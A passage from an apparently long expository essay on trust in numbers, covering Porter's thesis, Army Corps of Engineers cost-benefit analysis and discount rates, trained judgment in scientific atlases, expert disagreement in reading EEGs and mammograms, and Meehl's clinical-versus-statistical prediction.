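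Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, because the accountants were worse off on every one. They were also the only group that had to defend itself after a national financial disaster. The French case does count against a simpler explanation, that strong governments impose rules on experts. The French state was highly centralised, yet its engineers kept their discretion because they belonged to it. The American accountants worked in private firms and faced the government from outside.

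### The argument over discretion

The experts' best argument for discretion is that cases differ in ways whoever writes a rule cannot foresee. The actuary of the clergymen's company knows how long clergymen live, and the accountant knows that the two warehouses are worth the same. Forbidding them to use this knowledge makes the result less accurate. A rule also repeats its mistake wherever it applies, whereas independent experts will at least make different mistakes. When Florin interviewed him for the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter said he thought that such experts, if outsiders trusted them, would adjust their methods and make exceptions where these seemed necessary, with a clear conscience.

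The best reply is that the same freedom can hide error and self-interest. The publicans' company in the earlier example needs £55,500 and holds £50,000. If its actuary may choose his own assumptions, he can assume that publicans live another 20 years and that the company will earn 5 per cent, and report that it needs only £37,700 and has more than £12,000 to spare. A policyholder who reads the report cannot tell whether the actuary is dishonest, sincerely shares the optimism of the directors who pay him, or has used sound judgment.

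Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. Porter gives the example of a welfare system in which a few officials decide who needs help. Even without ill will, he adds, they may respond most readily to the suffering of people near them, which especially disadvantages applicants they see as different from themselves. A fixed rule will sometimes refuse a person who plainly deserves help, but it makes favoring a friend harder.

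Ravetz sees a similar weakness in the closed, informal style of regulation that the Victorian actuaries had recommended and that he thought persisted in Britain in the 1990s. He blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds. Without one, outsiders had little evidence to challenge official reassurance. One epidemic cannot show whether open, rule-bound regulation generally works better, and Ravetz wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the American system had flaws of its own.

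The example of the clergymen and publicans shows that a well-informed, honest actuary can do better than a uniform rule, but not that real actuaries did. To find that out, somebody would have had to compare their past valuations with what the companies later earned and paid, and with the results of a fixed rule applied to the same companies. The witnesses' experience and good character could not replace that comparison.

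Porter told Florin that professional judgment can temper rules, so that their intent carries some weight against their literal wording. British law eventually combined judgment and rules in a different way. After the Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed in 1869, Parliament passed an act in 1870 that required life insurers to publish their accounts and, at intervals, a valuation by an actuary. The actuary could still choose his mortality table and interest rate, but he had to state which he had used. Most policyholders could do little with this information, but a rival company's actuary could repeat the calculation with less optimistic assumptions and publish the difference.

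## Cost-benefit analysis in the US Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers, a branch of the army that builds dams, harbours, canals and flood defences for civilian use, also had rivals who could recalculate its figures. By the 1940s the Corps was defending its projects with a benefit-cost ratio, a project's estimated benefits divided by its estimated costs. A ratio above 1 means the project is expected to be worth more than it costs. The Corps is the longest case study in Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, and his account of why public offices rely on numbers depends heavily on it.

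According to the National Academies, the permanent Corps dates from 1802. It took on civilian work after the War of 1812, when clearing rivers and improving harbours helped trade. Many Americans, though, objected to a federal agency building roads and canals.

### Review boards and the test of 1936

At the start of the twentieth century, army engineers around the country reported to Congress on which rivers and harbours deserved money. Theodore Burton, who chaired the House Committee on Rivers and Harbors, complained in 1902 that each engineer had his own standard, so one might recommend a $100,000 improvement while a more cautious colleague advised against a $25,000 one that would do more good. Waugh and Hourigan (1980) reprint his speech in *A History of the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors*, along with a report in which his committee put the cost of all the improvements estimated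 so far at more than $300 million. The committee expected to postpone or reject many of them.

Burton wanted a permanent board of five engineers to review the reports by a uniform standard. The Chief of Engineers, George Gillespie, asked instead for boards of his own division engineers. Waugh and Hourigan think he may have seen a permanent board as a threat to his authority. Congress sided with Burton and created the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors that June. The act required the board to consider how much trade a project would serve, at present and in the foreseeable future, and what it would cost to build and maintain.

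The act contained no formula. Engineers had judged projects differently, so Burton's remedy was to have five of them judge every project, and the board's uniformity came from this small group of experts. By the 1920s, according to the National Academies, the board expected the benefits of any project it recommended to exceed the costs. In 1927 Congress ordered the Corps to study every major river basin in the country. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) explains that the resulting "308 reports", named after the House document that listed the studies, included some estimates of benefits and costs. In his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter writes that people usually accepted the Corps's numbers in this period on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods.

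The *Flood Control Act* of 1936 called floods "a menace to national welfare" and declared flood control a proper activity of the federal government. It required a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed its estimated costs. Engineers therefore had to count gains to farmers, towns and shippers as well as to the Treasury, and Congress left them to work out how.

Porter, quoted by the National Academies, called the act a heroic attempt by Congress to "control its own bad habits". The main bad habit was trading votes. *Over A Barrel*, Facing South's critical article about waterways in the American South, reports that in a later period a congressman who wanted a dam in his district had to support his colleagues' dams, however bad they were. A legal test at least let Congress turn down a project without accusing its sponsor of anything.

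### Opponents and rival agencies

The laws of the 1930s greatly increased both spending on water projects and the number of people who wanted to stop them. Electricity companies saw federal dams that generated power as creeping socialism, and railroads objected to subsidised competition from canals. According to Porter, both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had previously been cosy, and made the Corps explain how it had sampled shippers, forecast freight, calculated savings over other forms of transport and chosen its interest rate. The electricity companies complained that the Corps ignored changes in power consumption over the day. This was reasonable, because electricity is worth less at three in the morning than in the early evening, and applying the evening price to both overstates the value of a dam.

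The opponents won few of these disputes, but the Corps could no longer defend a figure by appealing to its experience. Ravetz, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that when an interest as powerful as the railways opposed a project, the two sides argued more about the quality of the experts than the details of the calculations.

Other federal agencies caused the Corps more serious trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, while the Department of Agriculture tried to prevent soil erosion and help small farmers. Their work overlapped with that of the Corps, most notoriously on the Kings River in California, where both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build the same large dam. One reservoir can serve both flood control and irrigation, but it needs empty space to catch a flood and plenty of stored water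 to irrigate fields in summer.

Farmers also took sides. Federal reclamation law let each owner receive cheap water for only 160 acres, so large landowners had good reason to prefer the Corps. Ravetz writes that each agency had cost-benefit analyses to suit its mandate, and that small and large farmers manipulated these analyses in their own dispute.

A presidential directive was meant to settle which agency would build the Kings River dam by calculating whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefits. But the Corps and the Bureau measured benefits by different methods and reached contradictory answers. Porter reports that Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and open political fighting went on for more than a decade. The Corps eventually built the dam, but the Bureau also got a role. In Fresno State's *Stan Barnes interview, part 1*, Barnes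 recalls that when the dam was finished, the local water users still had no agreement on storage and still had to negotiate government contracts with the Bureau.

The agencies tried to prevent more such fights by agreeing on common rules. In 1950 a committee of federal water agencies issued *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, which became known as the Green Book after its cover. The committee advised analysts to compare conditions in a valley with and without the dam, instead of before and after construction. If farm output was already rising by 2 per cent a year, for example, they should not count that growth as a benefit of the dam. The committee also advised them to judge benefits to the nation as a whole, which might gain nothing when a factory moved from one valley to another.

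The Green Book was only advice, and agencies continued to calculate costs and benefits differently. Porter's chapter on the Corps explains that when the agencies could not negotiate uniform methods, they had to find a basis in economic theory for techniques they had improvised. They increasingly hired academic economists to apply the methods, under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget and later of the courts.

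### How an interest rate can decide whether to build a dam

A dam costs a great deal up front and brings benefits over many years, so an analyst has to decide how much a future dollar is worth today. This depends on the discount rate, an interest rate that reduces the value of later benefits. If a dam yields benefits of *A* dollars a year for *n* years and the rate is *r*, their present value is *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*.

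A hypothetical dam costs $100 million and yields benefits of $4 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the benefits are worth 28.4 times the annual amount, or about $113 million, so the dam passes with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.13. At 4 per cent, the multiplier is 21.5 and the benefits are worth about $86 million, so the dam fails with a ratio of 0.86. Only the discount rate differs between the two calculations, and the dam breaks even at a rate of about 3.15 per cent.

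Most of the difference comes from the later years. The first year's $4 million is worth about $3.9 million today at either rate, but the $4 million from the fiftieth year is worth $1.16 million at 2.5 per cent and $0.56 million at 4 per cent. A low rate therefore favours long-lasting projects such as dams over projects that repay their cost quickly.

There are good arguments for both rates. An official might choose the lower one because the government can borrow at 2.5 per cent. A critic could answer that taxpayers would have earned 4 per cent on the money if they had kept it. Measuring the river cannot settle their disagreement, because it is about what society gives up when it builds a dam.

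An analyst who has to use 4 per cent can still make the dam pass the cost-benefit test by changing what the calculation includes. Each row of the table shows one change to the example.

| Change to the calculation at 4 per cent | Ratio |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.86 |
| Count benefits for 100 years instead of 50 | 0.98 |
| Add 700,000 recreational visits a year, valued at $1 each | 1.01 |
| Add secondary benefits equal to a fifth of the direct benefits | 1.03 |
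| Add one life saved every five years, valued at $5 million | 1.07 |

Boating and picnics on the new lake are real benefits, but visitors may pay nothing for them, so the analyst has to choose a price. Secondary benefits are gains to businesses that serve the people who benefit directly, such as a mill that grinds the extra grain. The nation gains from them only if the mill's workers and machines would otherwise have been idle or less productive. Leaving lives out because they have no price has the same effect on the ratio as valuing them at zero. Optimism about costs also matters, because at 2.5 per cent, a 20 per cent overrun would reduce the ratio from 1.13 to 0.95.

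The Corps faced this problem at Beaver Dam in Arkansas. According to the Beaver Water District's *US Congress Authorizes Beaver Dam Construction*, Congress authorised the dam for flood control and hydroelectric power, although the analysis was unfavourable when it counted only those two purposes. The lake now also provides drinking water. Adding such a purpose can improve a project or just help it pass the cost-benefit test, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

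### Porter's thesis

Porter (2020), in *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, argues that political and social pressure explains much of the prestige of numbers, which is usually attributed to other fields copying their success in the natural sciences. In his view, the use of numbers spreads most where experts are weak, outsiders are suspicious and people distrust private negotiation. An official in that position has the most to gain from what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, in which results are reached by explicit rules.

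Porter also describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". In the invented example, an official who refuses the dam at a 4 per cent discount rate can tell the valley's residents that the ratio was only 0.86. He seems to be reporting a result, although whoever chose the rate made the decision. He is also safer from criticism than an official who says that, in his judgment, the valley does not need a dam.

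Critics on the left have called cost-benefit economists technocrats who took over political decisions. Porter agrees that the methods helped officials contain or bypass public debate, but he does not think they created a new ruling elite. He describes the economists' influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". They could work close to power because people assumed they were only applying rules, and evidence that one of them had acted "arbitrarily or creatively" was damaging.

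The Corps clearly fits two of Porter's three conditions. It faced suspicious outsiders in the railroads and electricity companies, and critics disliked its private bargains with congressmen. It fits the third condition, weakness, less clearly, because Congress usually supported it and it had more than a century of engineering behind it. Porter's point must be that the Corps was exposed, because it answered to several powerful bodies and could not make all of them defer to its judgment, as French state engineers more often could. This is a reasonable use of the word "weak", but it risks making the thesis circular, since weakness cannot explain why an agency adopted strict rules if those rules are the main sign that it was weak.

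Changes within the Corps test Porter's thesis better than comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways. The Corps faced little organised opposition until about 1940 and standardised little. Opposition then grew considerably and the Corps standardised much more, as the thesis predicts, while remaining the same organisation with the same kind of officers. But spending on water projects had also grown enormously, and an agency with far more money to divide would have needed better methods even if everyone had trusted it.

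### Whether the ratio constrained the Corps

In a 2020 essay, Porter writes that the engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis reluctantly. They already had firm ideas about which rivers suited dams or canals, and political negotiation had always been part of planning. When critics challenged them, they took up "the pose that it was all a matter of calculation". At this stage, they used the cost-benefit ratio largely to justify choices they had made on other grounds.

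Once the engineers claimed to decide by calculation, opponents could hold them to that standard in public hearings and in court. Rough estimates had satisfied friendly congressmen, but now the engineers had to support them with formal methods. A project's supporters could still manipulate the assumptions, but they had to do so in a document that a hostile railroad economist would read.

The review process also led to refusals. The Corps's engineers were already advising against some projects before 1902, as Burton's $25,000 example shows, and Congress created the board partly to exclude "unworthy projects". In a foreword to the history by Waugh and Hourigan, a board member concedes that the board had not always brought the Chief of Engineers good news. Refusals alone do not prove that the ratio mattered, because a reviewer might have disliked a project before calculating its ratio. Refusals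 could also help a congressman, who could please voters by requesting a survey of a hopeless canal and then let the Corps take the blame for rejecting it.

Congress did not always accept the results. By 1914 the board had been conducting reviews for twelve years, but Burton, by then a senator, thought a $73 million rivers and harbours bill still contained many unworthy projects. He spoke against it for a total of twenty-one hours, until its supporters gave in. Facing South reports that Congress often exempted bad projects from its own minimum guidelines.

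A dispute over waterways in the 1960s provides evidence for both views. The Corps had tightened the way it estimated savings to shippers. If a railroad charges $5 a ton and barges on a new canal would charge $3, the canal seems to save $2 a ton. But the railroad may cut its price to $3.50 to compete, and the canal would then save only 50 cents a ton. On 10 million tons a year, the estimated benefit falls from $20 million to $5 million. The Corps's new criteria required its analysts to allow for such competition and for likely improvements in technology, steps that Resources called "highly rational and even courageous".

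The Eno Center for Transportation has published documents from the dispute. Sixteen members of Congress raised it with President Johnson in a letter in February 1966. The White House wanted to let the new Secretary of Transportation rewrite the standards, but Congress wrote into the act creating his department that analysts should use the freight rates charged at the time of the study. In the example, this rule restores the saving of $2 a ton. In 1974 Congress also let many older projects keep a discount rate of 3.25 per cent after the government had raised the rate for new ones.

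Congress could choose assumptions that suited its projects, but it would hardly have legislated about freight rates and discount rates if the benefit-cost ratio had not mattered. A low ratio gave opponents an argument, so a project's supporters needed either a better ratio or a formal exemption.

A favourable ratio did not guarantee construction either. In 1962 Congress authorised a Corps dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River that would have created a 37-mile lake. The government bought land for the project, but according to a study by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, construction had not begun by about 1975 and had become much less likely. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, according to a critique from the Cato Institute, cost-benefit analysis failed to end a long conflict over flood control and contributed to the deadlock.

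These cases suggest that the ratio constrained the Corps most when a project had determined opponents and Congress was divided. When nearly everyone in Congress wanted a dam, the rules could be relaxed. A researcher could test this by collecting the ratios of all the projects the Corps recommended. If its analysts adjusted their assumptions until favoured projects passed, unusually many ratios should lie just above 1 and unusually few just below.

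Reviewers have continued to press for clearer calculations. In *Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office examined eight of the Corps's flood studies. It found that the Corps had followed its six-step planning process, but argued that the Corps should be more open about its evaluations.

### Objections to Porter's thesis

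Strong institutions use numbers too. French state engineers calculated the value of bridges while keeping their discretion, and physicists, who have great prestige, quantify almost everything. Porter replies that weakness explains strict rules for using numbers better than it explains the use of numbers. As he says of accountants, "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". Ravetz's review of *Trust in Numbers* describes the book's example of high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on their knowledge of one another when deciding which results to believe. Lower-ranking staff do much of the disciplined technical work, but the leading researchers do not leave their decisions to a standard procedure.

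This reply makes the thesis more precise but narrower. Porter can explain why the Corps had to publish a ratio and defend each step of the calculation, but he has less to say about why engineers would want to estimate benefits at all, since such estimates are useful in any institution.

Another objection is that people sometimes adopt numbers because they are useful. Burton had to compare a $100,000 project with a $25,000 one, and a consistent estimate of benefits would have helped him even if he had trusted both engineers completely. Congress still needs a way to compare projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, demand for Corps projects exceeds what the agency can deliver with its recent funding, so Congress has to choose among them.

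Porter does not deny that calculation can be useful. He told Florin that accountants and economists developed their methods to solve their own problems, and never simply by imitating science. But he argues that usefulness does not explain why the methods became so rigid, or why experts gave up their freedom to make exceptions. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter 2007) ties the demand for standard rules to the political constraints under which the agencies worked.

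Distrust is one reason for fixed rules, but people who trust each other also need a common unit to add up their results. In 1902 Burton complained mainly that honest engineers used different standards, which made their reports hard to compare. The fight over the Kings River involved both problems. The agencies needed a common method to compare irrigation with flood control, and each suspected that the other would choose a method that favoured itself.

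Porter returned to these questions in 2020, when his publisher reissued *Trust in Numbers* with a new preface on the current enthusiasm for quantitative methods, particularly where science meets bureaucracy. In his essay that year, he explains that the trust in his title was a more or less conscious decision to put complications aside to reduce ambiguity, rather than blind faith in calculation. He describes his history as a story "not so much one of spontaneous trust as of ineluctable distrust".

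Porter's example in the essay is Covid-19. Young people returning from skiing holidays in northern Italy and residents of nursing homes in New Jersey died at very different rates, but this did not show that one place had better doctors or more careful diagnosis. Epidemiologists must adjust such figures, which they learn to do through mathematical study and long experience. Porter writes that in a bitter public controversy, even admired experts may prefer a simple rule, so that nobody can accuse them of manipulating the analysis. An epidemiologist who publishes the unadjusted death rates avoids that accusation but may mislead readers about the hospitals.

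## The return of the trained eye in twentieth-century science

In the first half of the twentieth century, makers of scientific atlases had a problem like that of Porter's epidemiologists. They had photographs and tracings that nobody had improved by hand, but beginners could not read them.

### What automatic records left undecided

Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, describes two complaints about automatic records. The records contain artefacts, which are marks from the apparatus instead of the object, and they can bury an important feature among trivial ones. A scientist who had promised not to interfere could neither remove the artefacts nor bring out the feature.

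When Robert Howard and his colleagues mapped the magnetic fields of the Sun, the unedited output of their instruments was too distorted to use, and they acknowledged that separating artefacts from real effects took a certain "subjectivity". The lunar cartographer V. A. Firsoff thought that photographs of the Moon could be dangerously misleading. Shadows in a crater shorten as the Sun rises over it, so two photographs of the same ground can seem to show different landscapes. Firsoff wanted an artist to study many photographs, work out which differences came from the light, and draw the map by hand.

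Such a map contained its maker's opinions, and a strict follower of mechanical objectivity would have objected to that. But anyone with the same photographs could check whether a crater on the map appeared in them.

### Reading brain waves

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Pens draw the changing voltages as wavy lines on moving paper. Newspapers of the 1930s compared these tracings to photographs and films, and Lysen (2020) writes in *Brainmedia* that this made the new technique seem more objective. But the pens also respond to a blink, a clenched jaw or a loose electrode, and nothing on the paper labels the resulting marks as artefacts.

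Frederic and Erna Gibbs, a married couple in Boston, published their *Atlas of Electroencephalography* in 1941. By the following year their laboratory had examined about 10,000 people. They taught readers to recognise patterns such as that of petit mal epilepsy, in which a child stops and stares for a few seconds, then carries on as if nothing had happened. During a seizure, the tracing shows a sharp spike followed by a rounded wave, about three times a second, over much of the head. At a paper speed of three centimetres a second, each spike and wave together take up about one centimetre.

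A reader first checks whether a suspicious shape could be an artefact. A blink, for example, appears mainly at the front of the head, and a loose electrode affects only the lines connected to it. The reader then considers the patient's age and whether the patient was awake, because slow waves that would be alarming in an alert adult are normal in a sleeping child. The reader compares the shape with known seizure patterns only after these checks.

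The Gibbses had tried to make a machine do part of this work. In 1938 Frederic Gibbs and the engineer Albert Grass published a method for breaking a tracing down into its frequencies, to show how much activity it contained at three waves a second, at ten, and so on. But two different tracings can give the same total. A wave's power is proportional to the square of its height, so three seconds of waves 200 microvolts high have about the same total power as thirty seconds of waves 63 microvolts high. The short burst might be a seizure, and the longer stretch might come from a healthy child falling asleep. An experienced reader would see the difference immediately from the shape and timing of the waves.

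The Gibbses wrote in their atlas that "accuracy should not be sacrificed to objectivity", a phrase Daston and Galison use as a heading in their book. They added that, except for special purposes, analysis should be intellectual work and not an electromechanical process. By "objectivity" they meant reliance on machines and measured indices. In the 1941 preface, which Daston and Galison quote, they still recommended using indices wherever possible, but considered a "seeing eye" the most valuable instrument a reader could have.

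Their argument for the trained eye was weaker than their evidence. They claimed a trained observer could often tell "an Eskimo from an Indian" better at a glance than by body measurements. This racial comparison assumes that the observer is right, which a sceptic would want them to prove.

They taught the skill through examples, and promised in the preface that readers would learn to see at a glance what others had taken many hours to find. Teachers still use this method. For example, *Electroencephalography (EEG)* (Britton, Frey and Hopp, 2016) combines an introductory text with an atlas of normal and abnormal findings in adults, children and infants.

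A second expert can check a reading of an EEG by examining the same tracing without knowing the first expert's conclusion. For petit mal, a parent with no skill in reading tracings can also check that the pattern and the seizure go together, by watching whether the child stops responding whenever the pens draw spikes and waves.

Expert agreement meant much less when there was no visible seizure to compare with the tracing. William Lennox, who led the Boston research on epilepsy, found abnormal tracings in symptom-free relatives of his patients. He took this to support his belief that epilepsy was hereditary, and called for marriage counselling and strict eugenic measures. A second reader could have confirmed that a relative's tracing was unusual, but not that the relative was ill or would have epileptic children. Psychiatrists who looked for distinctive brain waves in schizophrenia also lacked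 such a check, and their early findings did not hold up.

### Sorting stars by comparison

Astronomers photograph a star's spectrum by passing its light through a prism, which spreads the light into a strip crossed by dark lines at the wavelengths the star's outer layers absorb. In 1943 William Morgan, Philip Keenan and Edith Kellman of Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin published *An Atlas of Stellar Spectra*, with photographs of the spectra of standard stars and instructions for classifying other stars by comparison.

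The Sun is a G2 V star in the system that grew out of their atlas. The letter and digit give its place in the sequence O, B, A, F, G, K and M, which runs from the hottest stars to the coolest, with each letter divided into as many as ten steps. The Roman numeral gives its luminosity, the total light it emits, from I for supergiants to V for ordinary dwarfs such as the Sun.

To classify a star, an astronomer photographs its spectrum with the same equipment used for the standard stars and compares the plates. The astronomer finds the two standards that the star falls between, decides which it resembles more, and then looks for signs of luminosity. The hydrogen lines are narrow in a white supergiant, because the gas in its outer layers is very thin, and broad in a white main-sequence star (type A V). In cooler stars, a line of ionised strontium becomes stronger relative to nearby iron lines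 as luminosity increases.

Morgan, Keenan and Kellman admitted that this might seem vague. "Nothing is measured; no quantitative value is put on any spectral feature," they wrote. They explained that the observer considers many features together, including the ratios of certain lines and the blurred shape of others, and is not always aware of everything that led to the conclusion. They compared this to recognising a face without measuring the head.

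A single measurement would often fail to classify a star. Hydrogen lines are strongest near type A0 and weaken in both hotter and cooler stars, so a hot B star and a much cooler F star can have hydrogen lines of equal strength. An astronomer who looks at the whole spectrum will notice helium lines in the B star and many metal lines in the F star.

Measuring several features at once could solve this problem, but Morgan and his colleagues thought it would be difficult and unnecessary. That was reasonable in 1943, when someone would have had to measure each line on each plate by hand. Computers can also classify spectra. Richard Gray and Christopher Corbally later wrote a program, which they described in 2014, that does this by comparing spectra with standards, much as a human classifier does.

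Beginners could learn the method by classifying stars whose types were already known. Because the standards were named stars, an astronomer who doubted another's classification could photograph the star and its standards with a different telescope. If one astronomer called a star G2 and another called it G5, they could state the size of their disagreement and use the same standards to settle it.

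Astronomers used a star's luminosity class to estimate its distance, so errors in classification led to errors in distance. Apparent brightness falls with the square of the distance, so if two stars look equally bright but one gives out 100 times as much light, that star must be ten times as far away. Mistaking a giant for a dwarf could therefore put it at a tenth of its true distance. Star clusters offered an independent check on the classes. All the stars in a cluster are at nearly the same distance, so those with the higher luminosity classes should also look brighter.

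### X-rays and the range of the normal

An X-ray flattens the body into a plane, so a rib can cross a blood vessel in the image and produce a shadow that looks like a tumour. Grashey, who wrote X-ray atlases, recommended fixing metal tags to parts of a skeleton and X-raying it. A reader who knew where each tag was could learn how the projection shifted and distorted the bones in the image.

Metal tags could not show which unusual bones were healthy, so Grashey relied on his pictures of rare but harmless variations. Daston and Galison report that he called some of these pictures "wanted posters". He gave the most striking variations a "place of honour" in the X-ray laboratory. He wanted to stop doctors from blaming a patient's pain on an oddity that the patient had probably had for years.

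Some people, for example, have a kneecap that never joined into one bone, which looks much like a fracture on an X-ray. A radiologist checks whether the small piece lies at the upper outer corner, where this variation usually occurs, and whether its edges are smooth instead of sharp. An X-ray of the other knee may help, because the variation often occurs on both sides. A beginner who has seen only perfect kneecaps and broken ones would probably treat it as a fracture.

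Later authors were willing to alter the picture itself. In the 1960s the radiologists Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer argued in their atlas of the skull that a natural image could work against realism, because a critical lesion might be invisible against its surroundings. The surgeon Ivan Baronofsky similarly praised his illustrator, Daisy Stilwell. According to Galison, he thought she could easily have copied like a camera, and valued her for bringing out the features that justified the picture.

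Trainee radiologists learn by reading films and explaining their conclusions to a senior colleague, who corrects them. A second radiologist can read the same film independently, and an operation, a tissue sample or a post-mortem may later show who was right. Surgeons seldom operate on someone whose film looked normal, so these checks catch false alarms more easily than missed disease, and a radiologist who overlooks a small tumour may not find out for years, if ever.

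### How the expert differs from the genius

Galison argues that experts who alter images have a different aim from eighteenth-century naturalists such as Albinus, who also relied on long experience when he corrected his skeleton. Albinus was looking for a hidden type, whereas Schwartz and Golthamer were looking for a tumour in one particular skull, and a surgeon can check whether the tumour is there.

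Ordinary students can also learn an expert's skill, because studying examples teaches them what to look for in new cases. In a foreword to a 1952 atlas of particle tracks, the physicist Patrick Blackett wrote that physicists must study many photographs of every known kind of event before they can detect an unknown one. In another atlas, Gentner, Maier-Leibnitz and Bothe included a photograph of an electron spiralling through a gas in a magnetic field. They told readers to notice the irregular spacing of the spirals, which they attributed to collisions with gas atoms, and a sudden change of curvature around the seventeenth turn, which they attributed to the electron giving off a photon.

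The student also joins a community whose members have learned from the same examples. Daston and Galison describe the reader of an atlas as learning to see as a member of a particular scientific community rather than as an individual. This shared training makes mistakes easier to recognise and discuss, unless all the members have learned the same mistake.

Experts may still be unable to say how they reach a conclusion. *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) describes a new kind of scientist in the twentieth century who openly used intuition, expertise and the unconscious. Such a scientist can easily mistake a favourite theory for a trained perception. At the Nobel ceremony of 1906, Camillo Golgi showed drawings of nerve tissue that he called semi-schematic and "prepared according to nature". He had simplified them to fit his belief that the brain was one connected net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who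 shared the prize and thought the brain consisted of separate cells, was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat.

Cajal had used Golgi's staining method for much of his work. Both men were highly trained and had looked at very similar preparations, so training could not settle which of them was right. Electron microscopes later showed gaps between nerve cells, which supported Cajal.

### How often trained readers disagree

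For *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994), Joann Elmore and colleagues asked ten radiologists to read the mammograms, or breast X-rays, of the same 150 women. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for between 74 and 96 per cent of the women with cancer and between 11 and 65 per cent of those without it. The choice of radiologist therefore mattered for both groups, but much more for the women without cancer.

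EEG readers also disagree. In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (2020), Jin Jing and colleagues had eight experts judge whether each of 13,262 brief waveforms was a discharge of the kind that suggests epilepsy. On average, two experts agreed on about 72 per cent of the waveforms.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because people can agree by chance. If two readers each call half the waveforms abnormal at random, they will agree half the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

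κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The EEG experts' average kappa was about 0.49 for single waveforms. They agreed more, at about 0.69, on whether a patient's whole recording contained any such discharge, probably because a long recording gives a reader many chances to notice one clear example.

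Much of the disagreement seems to have come from differences in how cautious the experts were. Jing and colleagues built a statistical model that rated the shape of each waveform and gave each expert a personal cut-off, and it reproduced about 80 per cent of their decisions. Two readers may therefore see the same features but give different answers because one requires a sharper spike before calling it abnormal. A laboratory can reduce this disagreement by agreeing on a cut-off, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a case.

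Better agreement would not always make the readers right. In 1964 Frederic Gibbs, a co-author of the standard EEG atlas, testified in defence of Jack Ruby, who had shot Lee Harvey Oswald. Gibbs said that Ruby's EEG showed a rare form of epilepsy. The prosecution's experts disputed this, and the jury convicted Ruby. Neurologists have since found the same pattern, which the Gibbses had called "psychomotor variant", in healthy people who are becoming drowsy, and they now regard it as harmless.

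The mammogram study is more informative about accuracy than the waveform study, because Elmore and colleagues knew which women had cancer. Neither study compared the experts with a fixed formula, a comparison that psychologists had been making for clinical predictions since the 1950s.

### Trust among physicists

High-energy physics, which Porter discusses in *Trust in Numbers*, depended heavily on the trained eye. He draws on the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied physicists at large accelerator laboratories in California and Japan (*Beamtimes and Lifetimes*, 1988). The leading physicists mostly knew each other. They often heard about a result in conversation long before it was printed and judged it partly by who had built the detector and how careful that group had been in the past. This personal trust mattered more to them than formal rules.

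Such trust can save a lot of work. A detector has faults that its builders know well but cannot fully describe in an article, so an outsider with only the published numbers may be unable to tell a discovery from a fault. But a newcomer with a good result and no contacts in the field will find it harder to be taken seriously, and colleagues may be slow to question a famous group.

Physicists could check a skilled observer's claim instead of relying on reputation alone. In 1964 a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York announced a new particle, the omega-minus, based on a single photograph. Finding the event among many thousands of pictures took skill, but other physicists could measure how far the tracks curved in the magnetic field, calculate the particles' momenta, and check whether the totals before and after each decay matched. A theory had also predicted the particle and its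 approximate mass.

The field has since grown far beyond the circle Traweek described. When two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the Higgs boson in 2012, each had about 3,000 members. By then physicists expected a claim of discovery to reach five standard deviations, a signal so strong that background noise alone would produce it only about once in 3.5 million trials. Porter's account would suggest stricter rules in a community too large for its members to know each other. The physicists also had a technical reason for a strict rule, since a search through billions of collisions for something unusual will turn up many coincidences.

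## Statistical rules tested against expert prediction since 1954

A rule can win outsiders' trust and still give worse answers than the expert it replaces. Porter explains why public offices adopted rules, but he did not set out to compare how often the rules and the experts were right. Psychologists began making that comparison in the mid-twentieth century, using predictions about students, prisoners and psychiatric patients.

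### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) which of two ways of combining facts about a person better predicts what that person will do. The facts might include test scores, a criminal record and interview notes. A clinician can think them over and reach a conclusion, or a clerk can put them into a formula or look up the answer in a table.

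The comparison between statistical rules and experts is about how facts are combined, whatever their source. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. One item was whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale put about 81 per cent of the 343 patients in the right category of improvement, and the psychiatric staff about 45 per cent.

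A fair test gives the clinician and the formula the same information about the same people and compares their predictions with what later happens. The formula's weights should come from an earlier group of people, because weights fitted to one group will look more accurate on that group than on others.

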